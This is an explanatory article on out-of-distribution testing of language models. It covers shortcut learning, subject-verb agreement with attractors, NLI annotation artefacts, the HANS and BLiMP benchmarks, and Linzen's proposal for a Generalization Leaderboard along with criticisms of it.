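# Out-of-distribution testing of linguistic generalisation in language models

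## What does it mean to test a language model outside its training distribution?

Out-of-distribution testing means scoring a trained model on examples from a different source than its training examples. With language models, researchers use it mainly to find out what a model has learned about a language rather than about one collection of sentences. For example, a model that has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects should handle sentences unlike those it trained on. One that has instead learned a simpler pattern that happens to hold in most of the training text may score nearly as well on familiar material but fail elsewhere.

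### Training and scoring

A language model is a program, nowadays a neural network, that assigns probabilities to words in context. Linzen's *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* explains the training with the sentence "the cat is on the mat". After "cat", the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next word, "is", will get a higher probability in similar contexts. It repeats this for each word in a very large body of text. Some models, such as BERT, fill in blanks instead of predicting the next word. Google released BERT in 2018, and much of the research on this subject uses it.

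This first stage, called *pretraining*, teaches the model a lot about which words go together but doesn't teach it any particular task. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training the same network on a much smaller set of examples of one task, each labelled with the right answer, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

Researchers usually test a model by collecting one data set, shuffling it, setting a portion aside and training the model on the rest. The score is the share of the held-out portion that the model gets right. The held-out examples are new to the model, but they come from the same process as the training examples, and shuffling ensures that any statistical differences between the two sets are due to chance.

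We can treat the process that produces the training examples as a probability distribution, P, called the *training distribution*. An *in-distribution* test uses new examples drawn from P, and an *out-of-distribution* test uses examples drawn from some other distribution, Q. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, make the same distinction and point out that standard test sets in language processing are in-distribution.

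The test distribution Q can differ from the training distribution P in almost any way: it might contain another dialect, longer sentences, or sentences written by a linguist to include one rare construction. For language models in use, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, adds new laws, new software tools and hostile styles of prompt. Identifying such differences requires being able to describe P. This is easy for a fine-tuning set of known origin but much harder for a model pretrained on a large part of the web, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges before turning to a small model trained only on simple stories.

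### What an in-distribution score leaves open

A good in-distribution score is useful. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a kind of contract about the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution P. But the score does not establish which rule the model follows, although people sometimes read it that way.

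Suppose that every input x has one right answer, f(x), which the intended rule supplies, and that the model has in fact learned a rule h. Suppose also that the right answer to a given input stays the same wherever the input comes from, so that only the mix of inputs changes between P and Q. (Research on the subject commonly makes this assumption, under the name "covariate shift", as *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) notes.) The model then errs on exactly those inputs where h and f give different answers:

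accuracy under P = 1 − Pr_P(h(x) ≠ f(x))

accuracy under Q = 1 − Pr_Q(h(x) ≠ f(x))

Both lines concern the same inputs, those where the two rules disagree, but P and Q produce them at different rates. If these inputs make up 5% of P and all of Q, the same model scores 95% in distribution and zero out of distribution.

If no input is more than k times as likely under the test distribution Q as under the training distribution P, then the error under Q is at most k times the error under P. With an error of 5% under P, a k of 20 is enough to allow a score of zero under Q, and with an error of 1% it takes a k of 100. A higher in-distribution score therefore gives some protection, but not much when a test author deliberately chooses a rare construction, because sentences with that construction may be thousands of times more common in the test than in ordinary text.

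In the extreme case, the training distribution never produces an input on which the two rules disagree. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) uses this case in a proof about the limits of learning. The labelled training sample is the same whichever rule is true, so a learning procedure can't tell which one is, and whatever it learns will be wrong on some inputs under at least one of the rules. More data from the same source won't help, and neither will a held-out test from that source, because both rules score 100% on it.

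A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but isn't the rule the task is meant to teach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. A simple network learned to sort them and did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance. The network had learned to sort by position instead of shape, and because both rules fit every training picture, nothing in the training data could have corrected this.

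In that example the shortcut scored as well as the intended rule, but sometimes a shortcut scores better. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected some of the doctors' judgement, possibly including things not visible in the photograph, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse in distribution. Anyone choosing between the models by held-out score would have rejected the one that was better at diagnosis.

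### The keys to the cabinet

English verb agreement is a convenient example. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. A learner that follows the rule "agree with the subject" correctly produces "are", while one that follows "agree with the nearest noun" produces "is", because "cabinet" is the closest noun before the verb. Most sentences are like "the keys are rusty", where both rules give the same verb form.

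In this invented example, a held-out test has 10,000 ordinary sentences, and in 500 of them (5%) the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. A linguist also writes 1,000 sentences with subjects like "the keys to the cabinet", chosen so that the two rules always give different answers. Three learners take both tests.

| Learner (invented figures) | Ordinary sentences | Sentences chosen to separate the rules |
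|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the subject | 100% | 100% |
| Always agrees with the nearest noun | 95% | 0% |
| Agrees with the subject, but slips at random one time in twenty | 95% | 95% |

On ordinary sentences the learner with the wrong rule and the learner with the right rule and a little noise have the same score. A perfect 100% would rule out the nearest-noun rule, but real data sets contain ambiguous items and labelling mistakes, and real models rarely get everything right. The zero is informative in its own way too. Guessing between "is" and "are" would give about 50%, so a score far below that points to a learner that is consistently following some other rule. (If the linguist had mixed the 1,000 sentences with 1,000 easy ones and reported only the average, the nearest-noun learner would have scored 50% and looked like a guesser.)

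The invented 5% is close to the real figure. Linzen reports that in English Wikipedia, 95% of subject-verb dependencies have no noun of the opposite number between subject and verb. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a small network to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of cases overall. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. The nearest-noun rule would have been wrong on all of those sentences, so the network had clearly learned something better, though less reliable than its overall score suggests. Most real results similarly fall somewhere between the rows of the table.

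### What decides between two rules that fit

If the training data fit both rules, the choice between them has to come from the learner. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) illustrates this with a made-up word. Someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". A learner inclined towards shape will take "blick" to mean a triangle, and one inclined towards colour will take it to mean a blue thing. This tendency to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data is the learner's *inductive bias*.

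In the same paper, the researchers turn the agreement example into an experiment. They trained networks only on sentences where the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule give the same answer, then tested them on sentences where the answers differ. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses the same design and points out that a learner with the nearest-noun rule will, by construction, score 100% in distribution and 0% on the sentences where the rules differ. A network's answers on those sentences therefore reflect its bias.

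The source of the bias is harder to identify. The network's architecture and the details of the training procedure both affect it. Ahuja and colleagues found that the training objective does too, since networks trained to predict every word of the text favoured the subject rule more consistently than networks trained only to produce the answer. A bias is only a preference, and training data can override it. One type of network that McCoy and colleagues tested favoured the subject rule when the data fit both rules, but learned the nearest-noun rule almost perfectly when the data required it.

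A pretrained model has already been trained on a great deal of text before fine-tuning, and any preferences it learned from that text become part of its inductive bias for the new task. This is why both of these studies trained their networks from scratch.

### Two common kinds of test

Much of the evidence about shortcuts comes from *natural language inference* (NLI). The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, or neutral if it does neither. For example, the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me" contradicts the premise "You outwitted me". If the premise is that someone lives in Carrollton, the hypothesis that they have a house there is neutral, since they might rent a flat.

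A model normally learns the task by fine-tuning on pairs written by paid workers, and it can learn shortcuts from them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) considers a model that answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This model correctly answers that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly answers that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge". An out-of-distribution NLI test can consist largely of pairs like the second, which are scarce in the training set.

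The other format uses minimal pairs and needs no fine-tuning. A *minimal pair* is two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each whole sentence and counts the item as correct if the grammatical one gets the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, generated from templates that linguists wrote, and covers twelve areas of English grammar.

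Is probability a fair measure of grammar, though? Plenty of grammatical sentences are very improbable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express that message and on whether the wording contains an error. In a well-made pair the two sentences carry the same message. Roughly, then,

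P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(message) × P(no error)

P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ P(message) × P(this error)

and the message drops out when one compares them. In a badly made pair it doesn't. The older model GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than about several. The fair comparison for "The moon emerge" is "The moon emerges".

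Whether a test is out of distribution depends on where its items come from, not on its format. A held-out slice of an NLI data set is an in-distribution test, and somebody could build minimal pairs by altering sentences from the training corpus.

### Three open questions

We first need to settle how far in-distribution scores have misled people. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), Linzen considered the problem serious enough to propose a different way of ranking models. But models have changed since then. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) grant that earlier models often relied on misleading heuristics. They argue that today's models don't rely purely on shallow ones, but acknowledge that they don't always generalise as people seem to.

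It may also be impossible to define the training distribution of a model trained on much of the web. If so, it is unclear what it would mean for a test to lie outside that distribution.

Even when a test lies outside a model's training distribution, the model's errors may not show that it generalises differently from a person. People also sometimes fail to make the verb agree with its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet is".

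## How much do in-distribution scores overstate what a model has learned?

The best-known evidence dates from 2016 to 2020 and concerns models that are now obsolete, but it still matters historically because Linzen built his argument on it. The size and cause of the overstatement varied a lot from case to case.

### Hard sentences from the same source

The overstatement is mildest for verb agreement. Linzen and colleagues (2016) took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences, used 9% of them to train a network to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural, and kept 90% for testing so that they would have enough examples of rare constructions. The hard sentences came from the same corpus as the training sentences, so this was an in-distribution test with the results broken down by difficulty.

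An *attractor* is a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". The network made more errors when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and its error rate reached 17.6% with four attractors. When a single attractor stood inside a relative clause, the error rate was 9.9% if a word like "that" introduced the clause and 25% if no such word did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

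Very little of this shows up in an average. The researchers also trained a network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence, without the verbs or function words. Its overall error rate was only 4.2%, but after an attractor it was wrong 46.4% of the time, almost as often as if it had guessed. Few sentences contain an attractor, so those mistakes add little more than two percentage points to the overall error rate.

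Networks trained as language models did worse. One trained to predict every word preferred the wrong verb form in 6.78% of all sentences, and it did worse than guessing on the hardest ones. A much larger model from Google, with over a billion weights, was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone did not teach agreement well enough. That conclusion was out of date by 2019, when McCoy and colleagues noted in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that BERT, which learned mainly by filling in blanks, did well on agreement.

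### Answering without reading the premise

In natural language inference, the problem came from how researchers collected the data. For the Stanford data set, SNLI, they showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Researchers later built MultiNLI using the same procedure with text from other genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations.

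The workers found quick ways to do this. One caption read "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For the contradiction, a worker wrote that the woman is *not* taking money for her sticks, and for the neutral sentence that she is selling them to help provide for her family. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a caption, but it is rarely useful for writing a sentence that follows from one. Across hundreds of thousands of pairs, "not" therefore became good evidence for the label "contradiction", and models learned to use it as such. This isn't a valid rule of inference, since, as Linzen points out, "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

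Clues like this are called *annotation artefacts*, and two groups measured their effect by hiding the premise from the model. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, against 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69% on SNLI with a neural network. Their network did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten data sets they tried.

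Poliak and colleagues also looked for words that predicted the label. In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Of the hypotheses containing "sleeping", 88% were contradictions, probably because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" was also a clue to contradiction, which Gururangan and colleagues attributed to the many photos of dogs. Each of these words is fairly infrequent, so the classifiers must have combined many weak clues. They also used some legitimate knowledge. In one data set, the network could classify "Experts were sentient" as probably true and "The campaign was sentient" as probably false without seeing a premise.

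Gururangan and colleagues also examined whether models that saw both sentences relied on these clues. They divided each test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the figures were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard items by construction, so the full model was clearly using the premise too. The gap between easy and hard items suggests that artefacts raised the overall score, but it doesn't measure by how much, because the hard items may also be difficult for other reasons.

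### Two ways for a score to mislead

The agreement network's overall error rate of 0.83% is a good estimate of how often it would choose the wrong verb form in new Wikipedia sentences, and Wikipedia is a reasonable sample of edited written English. The figure misleads only readers who infer that the network can reliably find the subject of a sentence. Reporting the error rate on hard sentences separately prevents this mistake and requires no new data.

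The SNLI score is also accurate for new pairs that similar workers write from the same instructions. But researchers wanted to measure inference in general, and these pairs are a skewed sample of it, so the score is wrong as a measure of that task. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artefacts don't make any individual item incorrect, because the problem is the mix of items. A test author therefore has to find or write a different mix. In the talk *How well do neural NLP systems generalize?*, Linzen asked for test sets that give a realistic view of a system's abilities on the task "as theoretically defined".

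### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built such a test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), for models trained on MultiNLI. It targets three shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | A pair on which this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
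| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

They had reason to expect these shortcuts. In the MultiNLI training set, they found 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. In about half of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could handle those with another shortcut. The 261 pairs make up less than 0.1% of the training set. If the ordinary test set has a similar share, a model could get every such pair wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

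HANS contains 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the other half. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in either order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible. Where a pair depended on a particular use of a verb, they chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in the training set in each relevant pattern.

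After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts work, it scored between 95% and 99%. Where they fail, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, while guessing would have given 50%. It was wrong on every pair that swaps subject and object, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyer. Its average over all six groups was about 55%, close to chance.

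People also had some difficulty with HANS, but evidently not because they followed the shortcuts. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%. The researchers also tested crowd workers and discarded the answers of 105 who failed simple control questions. The remaining 95 scored 76%, while workers from the same population had scored 92% on MultiNLI. On HANS, the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), whereas BERT's errors were nearly all in one direction.

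A low HANS score doesn't estimate performance in everyday use either, since half of the pairs were included because a shortcut fails on them.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Those BERT figures came from a single fine-tuned model. In *BERTs of a feather*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Each run started from the same pretrained weights, and the runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

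On ordinary MultiNLI items, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. When the subject and object were swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. The original study's score of zero was therefore partly due to chance. The failure on subsequences was much more consistent across models, with none scoring above 14%.

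Comparing architectures on one run each is risky. The overlap scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across runs. If they roughly follow a bell curve, two runs of the same architecture will differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time. So if someone fine-tunes BERT and a rival model once each, and the rival scores 15 points higher, that reveals very little about which architecture is better. The average of ten runs would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The ordinary test can't be used to pick out the good runs, because all the runs score nearly the same on it.

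The researchers suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would have produced even more variation. They think the network can reach many solutions about equally easily from the training data, so which one it reaches depends on chance.

### Is the model at fault, or the data?

BERT might fail on HANS because it didn't learn the necessary grammar in pretraining. Or it might have learned the grammar but not use it, because hardly anything in MultiNLI shows that word order matters. The original HANS study offered some evidence for the second explanation. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT's score on HANS rose to almost 100%. But BERT might have just learned the templates, and HANS was no longer an out-of-distribution test after that training.

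Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested whether BERT lacked the relevant grammar or only failed to use it. They reasoned that BERT would need many examples of each construction if it lacked the grammar, but that a few examples of one construction should help with others if it already had it. They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the second as not following from the first. They added up to 1,215 such pairs to the training set and fine-tuned BERT again.

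With the largest set of added pairs, accuracy on the pairs where lexical overlap fails rose from 28% to 73%, while the MultiNLI score stayed at 84%. About 400 added pairs, or 0.1% of the training set, were enough for a perfect score on swapped subjects and objects. Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not target. On pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", it rose from 41% to 89%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words did not help, so BERT must have learned something from the grammar of the new examples.

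Accuracy fell somewhat on the pairs where the shortcut works. Accuracy on passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", was only 13%, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not have learned a usable representation of passives in pretraining. For most of the other overlap constructions, the results favour the view that BERT had learned the grammar but did not use it.

The training data allowed the shortcut, but BERT's inductive bias also didn't rule it out. Linzen observes that BERT can learn to use syntax for inference when the signal is strong enough but tends to use other heuristics where they work, whereas it would be hard to persuade a person to ignore syntax when reading a sentence.

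### Larger models and longer fine-tuning

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) showed in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* that much of the problem could disappear without changing the fine-tuning data. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on much more text, each in two sizes. They fine-tuned every model six times on MultiNLI and took the median score after one pass through the training data and after six passes.

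| Model | Passes | Ordinary MultiNLI items | HANS overlap pairs, entailed | HANS overlap pairs, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
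| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

The ordinary scores differ by less than six points from top to bottom, while those in the last column differ by almost 89 points. RoBERTa-large averaged 96% over both kinds of overlap pair, so this part of HANS was close to solved by 2022.

With longer training, BERT-base got many more of the non-entailed pairs right but began to fail on the entailed ones, so the average of the two columns rose only from about 50% to 53%. The model had largely stopped using the shortcut without getting much better at the task.

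Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at learning from rare cases, such as the few hundred MultiNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule. In support, they found that larger pretrained models predicted improbable sentences clearly better than smaller ones did, but probable sentences only slightly better.

Size did not help everywhere, though. The same researchers trained models to recognise paraphrases and tested them on PAWS, which includes pairs like "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". After six passes through the training data, RoBERTa-large scored 91.9% on ordinary items but recognised only 23.9% of the PAWS pairs that were *not* paraphrases, hardly more than the smaller RoBERTa's 21.9%.

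### HANS in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of BERT reproduce the earlier result. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, fine-tuned BERT in the standard way and, over three runs, got an average of 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Some newer models do no better. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 52.3% with a few worked examples in its prompt (*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, 2026), though this overall score doesn't show whether the model was guessing or labelling nearly every pair as entailment. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025), which compares several NLI test sets, found that a 32-billion-weight model fine-tuned on only 128 MultiNLI examples scored 87.4% on MultiNLI and 61.5% on HANS.

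All of these are small or lightly fine-tuned models. Few scores are available for leading models, because developers now prefer broad tests of reasoning. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) describes results on specific NLI data sets as scarce.

The closest substitute is a test with a different shortcut, which is to judge a conclusion by whether it is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on whether they could tell if the conclusion of a short argument followed logically. Six models got more than 95% right, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest. The answers of two small models from Meta's Llama family matched believability better than logic. Leading models have improved further since then. RoBERTa-large had almost solved the overlap pairs by 2022, so a leading model of 2026 is unlikely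 to conclude from "the doctors visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctors.

However, a high HANS score from such a model would be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and a model pretrained on much of the web may have seen its sentences. Boglioni and colleagues checked their own models for this kind of exposure, but in most cases the checks were inconclusive.

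## What did Linzen propose instead, and what is the case against it?

Linzen published his argument in July 2020 as a position paper, with no new experiments. He agreed that applications such as machine translation had improved, but he doubted whether researchers were getting closer to the older goal of a model that learns a language from about as much exposure as a person needs, and then handles new sentences and tasks as a person would. His critics mostly want a system that does one well-defined job reliably, and this difference in goals explains a good part of the disagreement.

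### PAID evaluation

Linzen named the usual way of ranking models *PAID*, for Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed. It has three stages:

1. Developers pretrain a network to predict words in a corpus of any size.
2. They fine-tune it on the training set of a classification task, such as NLI.
3. They test it on new examples from the same distribution as that training set.

The scores then go onto a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. One of the best known in 2020 was SuperGLUE, which averages a model's scores on several language-understanding tasks into one overall score.

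"Pretraining-agnostic" means that the ranking ignores how much text a model has already seen. BERT, released in October 2018, had trained on 3.3 billion words. By Linzen's estimates, XLNet had 13 billion in June 2019, RoBERTa had 28 billion a month later, and Google's T5 had about 130 billion that October. (Most developers reported only gigabytes, so he assumed 5.7 characters per word, including the space.)

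Linzen estimated that a person is exposed to fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. One of his sources is a set of recordings from the home of an MIT professor, whose child heard or spoke about eight million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months. Another study estimated about three million words a year for children in poorer Western families. Over 18 years, those rates come to roughly 115 million and 54 million words. The first total is a little above his limit, but T5's corpus was more than a thousand times larger than either.

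T5 led SuperGLUE at the time with 88.9%, just below the 89.8% of human annotators and more than 20 points above BERT's score of a few months earlier. Linzen attributed the jump mainly to scale, because the two models have similar architectures and training objectives. The source of the improvement may not matter to an engineer who only wants a model for a product, but a researcher can't tell from such a ranking which architecture learns best. A new network that learned a lot from 50 million words would rank far below T5, and few people would develop it further. Linzen raised the possibility that large networks of T5's type work well only with far more text than any person encounters, in which case the leaderboards were leading researchers away from his goal.

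"Identically distributed" means that the fine-tuning and test examples are split at random, so models get credit for learning accidental patterns, like the link between "not" and contradiction in SNLI. Unlike the models, the annotators who supplied the human score hadn't practised on hundreds of thousands of examples first.

These two complaints are independent, and out-of-distribution testing addresses only the one about accidental patterns. It doesn't measure how much text a model needed. The two aims can even conflict. RoBERTa, which had a larger pretraining corpus than BERT, did better on HANS, so someone who looked only at out-of-distribution scores might conclude that researchers should keep adding pretraining data, the trend that worried Linzen.

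### The Generalization Leaderboard

Linzen proposed a "Generalization Leaderboard" to supplement PAID or replace it. He wanted to keep scores because he thought that competing over a number allows a useful division of labour, in which some groups build tests, others invent models and others have the computers to train them. He objected that the groups with the computers were competing on PAID leaderboards while other groups documented the same models' failures in papers that had little influence on how anyone built the next model.

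Every model on Linzen's proposed leaderboard would learn from the same pretraining corpus. Separate rankings would cover models trained on smaller and smaller portions of that corpus, some below 100 million words, and perhaps models trained on CHILDES, a collection of speech addressed to children. Developers would also train and test their architecture separately in several languages, since children don't learn English before learning their own language, and an architecture that learns English quickly may do so because researchers have tuned it on English.

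One objection is that children also see and touch things, so comparing word counts is unfair. Linzen agreed that children have this other experience but doubted that any plausible amount of it could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. He suggested testing this by collecting data that combines language with images, training models on it, and using the leaderboard to measure how much it helps.

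Linzen proposed *normative evaluation*, in which experts write controlled data sets that define how a competent speaker should perform the task. He cited BLiMP's minimal pairs as an example. Researchers would not fine-tune models on the benchmark itself, because even a careful author may leave unintended patterns in it. A model would instead learn what the task is from another data set, ideally from very few examples.

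Finally, each entry would report its accuracy for every task and grammatical phenomenon, because a model with a mediocre average might handle one construction extremely well. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) gives a recent example of what a single average over BLiMP would hide. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, learned some of BLiMP's phenomena very well but scored well below chance on some sets of pairs. On one set about reflexive pronouns like "herself", its accuracy rose early in training and then declined.

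### Normative and adversarial tests

Linzen distinguished normative evaluation from *adversarial evaluation*, which usually targets a particular trained model. The tester takes an example that the model gets right and looks for a change that shouldn't affect the answer but makes the model fail. In a well-known 2017 study, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to the paragraph that a question was about, and many question-answering systems then gave a wrong answer.

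To build a normative test, researchers start from the task and write down the right answers, whether or not any existing model gets them wrong. A score of 100% is a valid result on such a test, whereas a model necessarily scores zero on an adversarial test set made up entirely of its own failures.

In practice, it is hard to separate normative tests from tests aimed at particular models. Linzen also wanted normative tests to be hard to pass with heuristics that ignore linguistic structure, so test writers have to guess which heuristics models use. HANS, for example, tests for shortcuts that models like BERT were expected to learn, although its sentences weren't chosen for having fooled BERT.

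### Two forerunners

Many of these ideas were already being discussed in 2019. In an article that year, Linzen had proposed linguistics as a "normative standard" for neural networks and explained why average word prediction can't serve as one. One of his examples was a comparison of two kinds of network by Tran, Bisazza and Monz. The network that was better at predicting words on average made three times as many agreement errors as the other when four attractors stood between subject and verb.

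Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, distinguished between learning a task and learning a data set. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where it reached an F1 score of 86.5. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100. The same model scored only 35.6 on TriviaQA, whose questions were written by trivia enthusiasts. A BERT trained on several data sets together, including TriviaQA, scored 72.5 on TriviaQA, so the low score didn't reflect a limit on what BERT could learn.

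They also proposed a way to reward fast learning. The model sees the examples in order and has to predict each answer after training only on the earlier ones. The score is the total cost of its predictions in bits:

codelength = Σ −log₂ P(right answer to example i | training on examples 1 to i − 1)

A right answer adds one bit to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 0.01 bits if the model gave it 99%. A low total therefore means that the model became accurate early. In practice, Yogatama and colleagues retrained the model only after each large batch of examples, and scored the first batch as blind guessing unless the model could already answer questions.

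On SQuAD, ordinary BERT had a codelength of 102.4 kilobits. A BERT first trained on other language tasks, including question answering, had a codelength of only 31.7 kilobits, though its final F1 score was barely higher (87.1 against 86.5). Codelength therefore captures a difference that the final score barely shows. But it counts only the examples of the new task, not pretraining or training on other tasks, so a developer could lower it by adding more of either. Linzen's fixed corpus would have prevented this.

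### Repairing in-distribution tests

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, start from much the same facts as Linzen. They call evaluation for many language-understanding tasks broken, and they cite HANS as evidence that high-scoring systems can fail on simple cases. But they think researchers can fix this without giving up in-distribution testing. In their view, a good benchmark covers the full range of language used in its domain and has no artefacts that let a poor model score well. Its labels are reliable, it has enough items to detect real differences between models, and it reveals harmful social biases.

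They mainly criticise adversarial filtering, in which the builders of a test keep only the items that some existing model gets wrong. Linzen had recommended exploring it further as a way to limit crowd workers' shortcuts. They argue that selecting such items is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Filtering removes whatever the reference model already does well, even if it is an essential part of the task. It also gives developers an odd incentive, because a new model can rank first by making different errors from the reference model rather than fewer. The items that would expose the new model's errors were never selected.

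Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this worry in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their filtering procedure trains many simple classifiers on a reference model's internal representations, discards the test items that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats. They ran it with 18 reference models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but after filtering with one of the strongest reference models, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The ranking of the models changed with the reference model, and a model usually did especially badly when the filter used its own pretrained base. Human annotators had also disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining items.

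Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reshuffling may be noise, since small differences can change the order when every model performs close to chance. Noise would still make the ranking unreliable, though.

None of this counts against HANS or BLiMP, whose items were not selected by whether a model failed on them. Bowman and Dahl speak of adversarial and out-of-distribution test sets almost as one thing, and Linzen's distinction is a fair reply to that part of their case. It doesn't answer their separate objection that experts tend to write items about phenomena their field already studies and considers important. Bowman and Dahl accept this in a test meant to diagnose one kind of failure, but not in a benchmark that sets priorities for a whole field. For example, linguists have written a great deal about reflexive pronouns, but that isn't evidence that reflexives matter much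 for understanding an ordinary paragraph.

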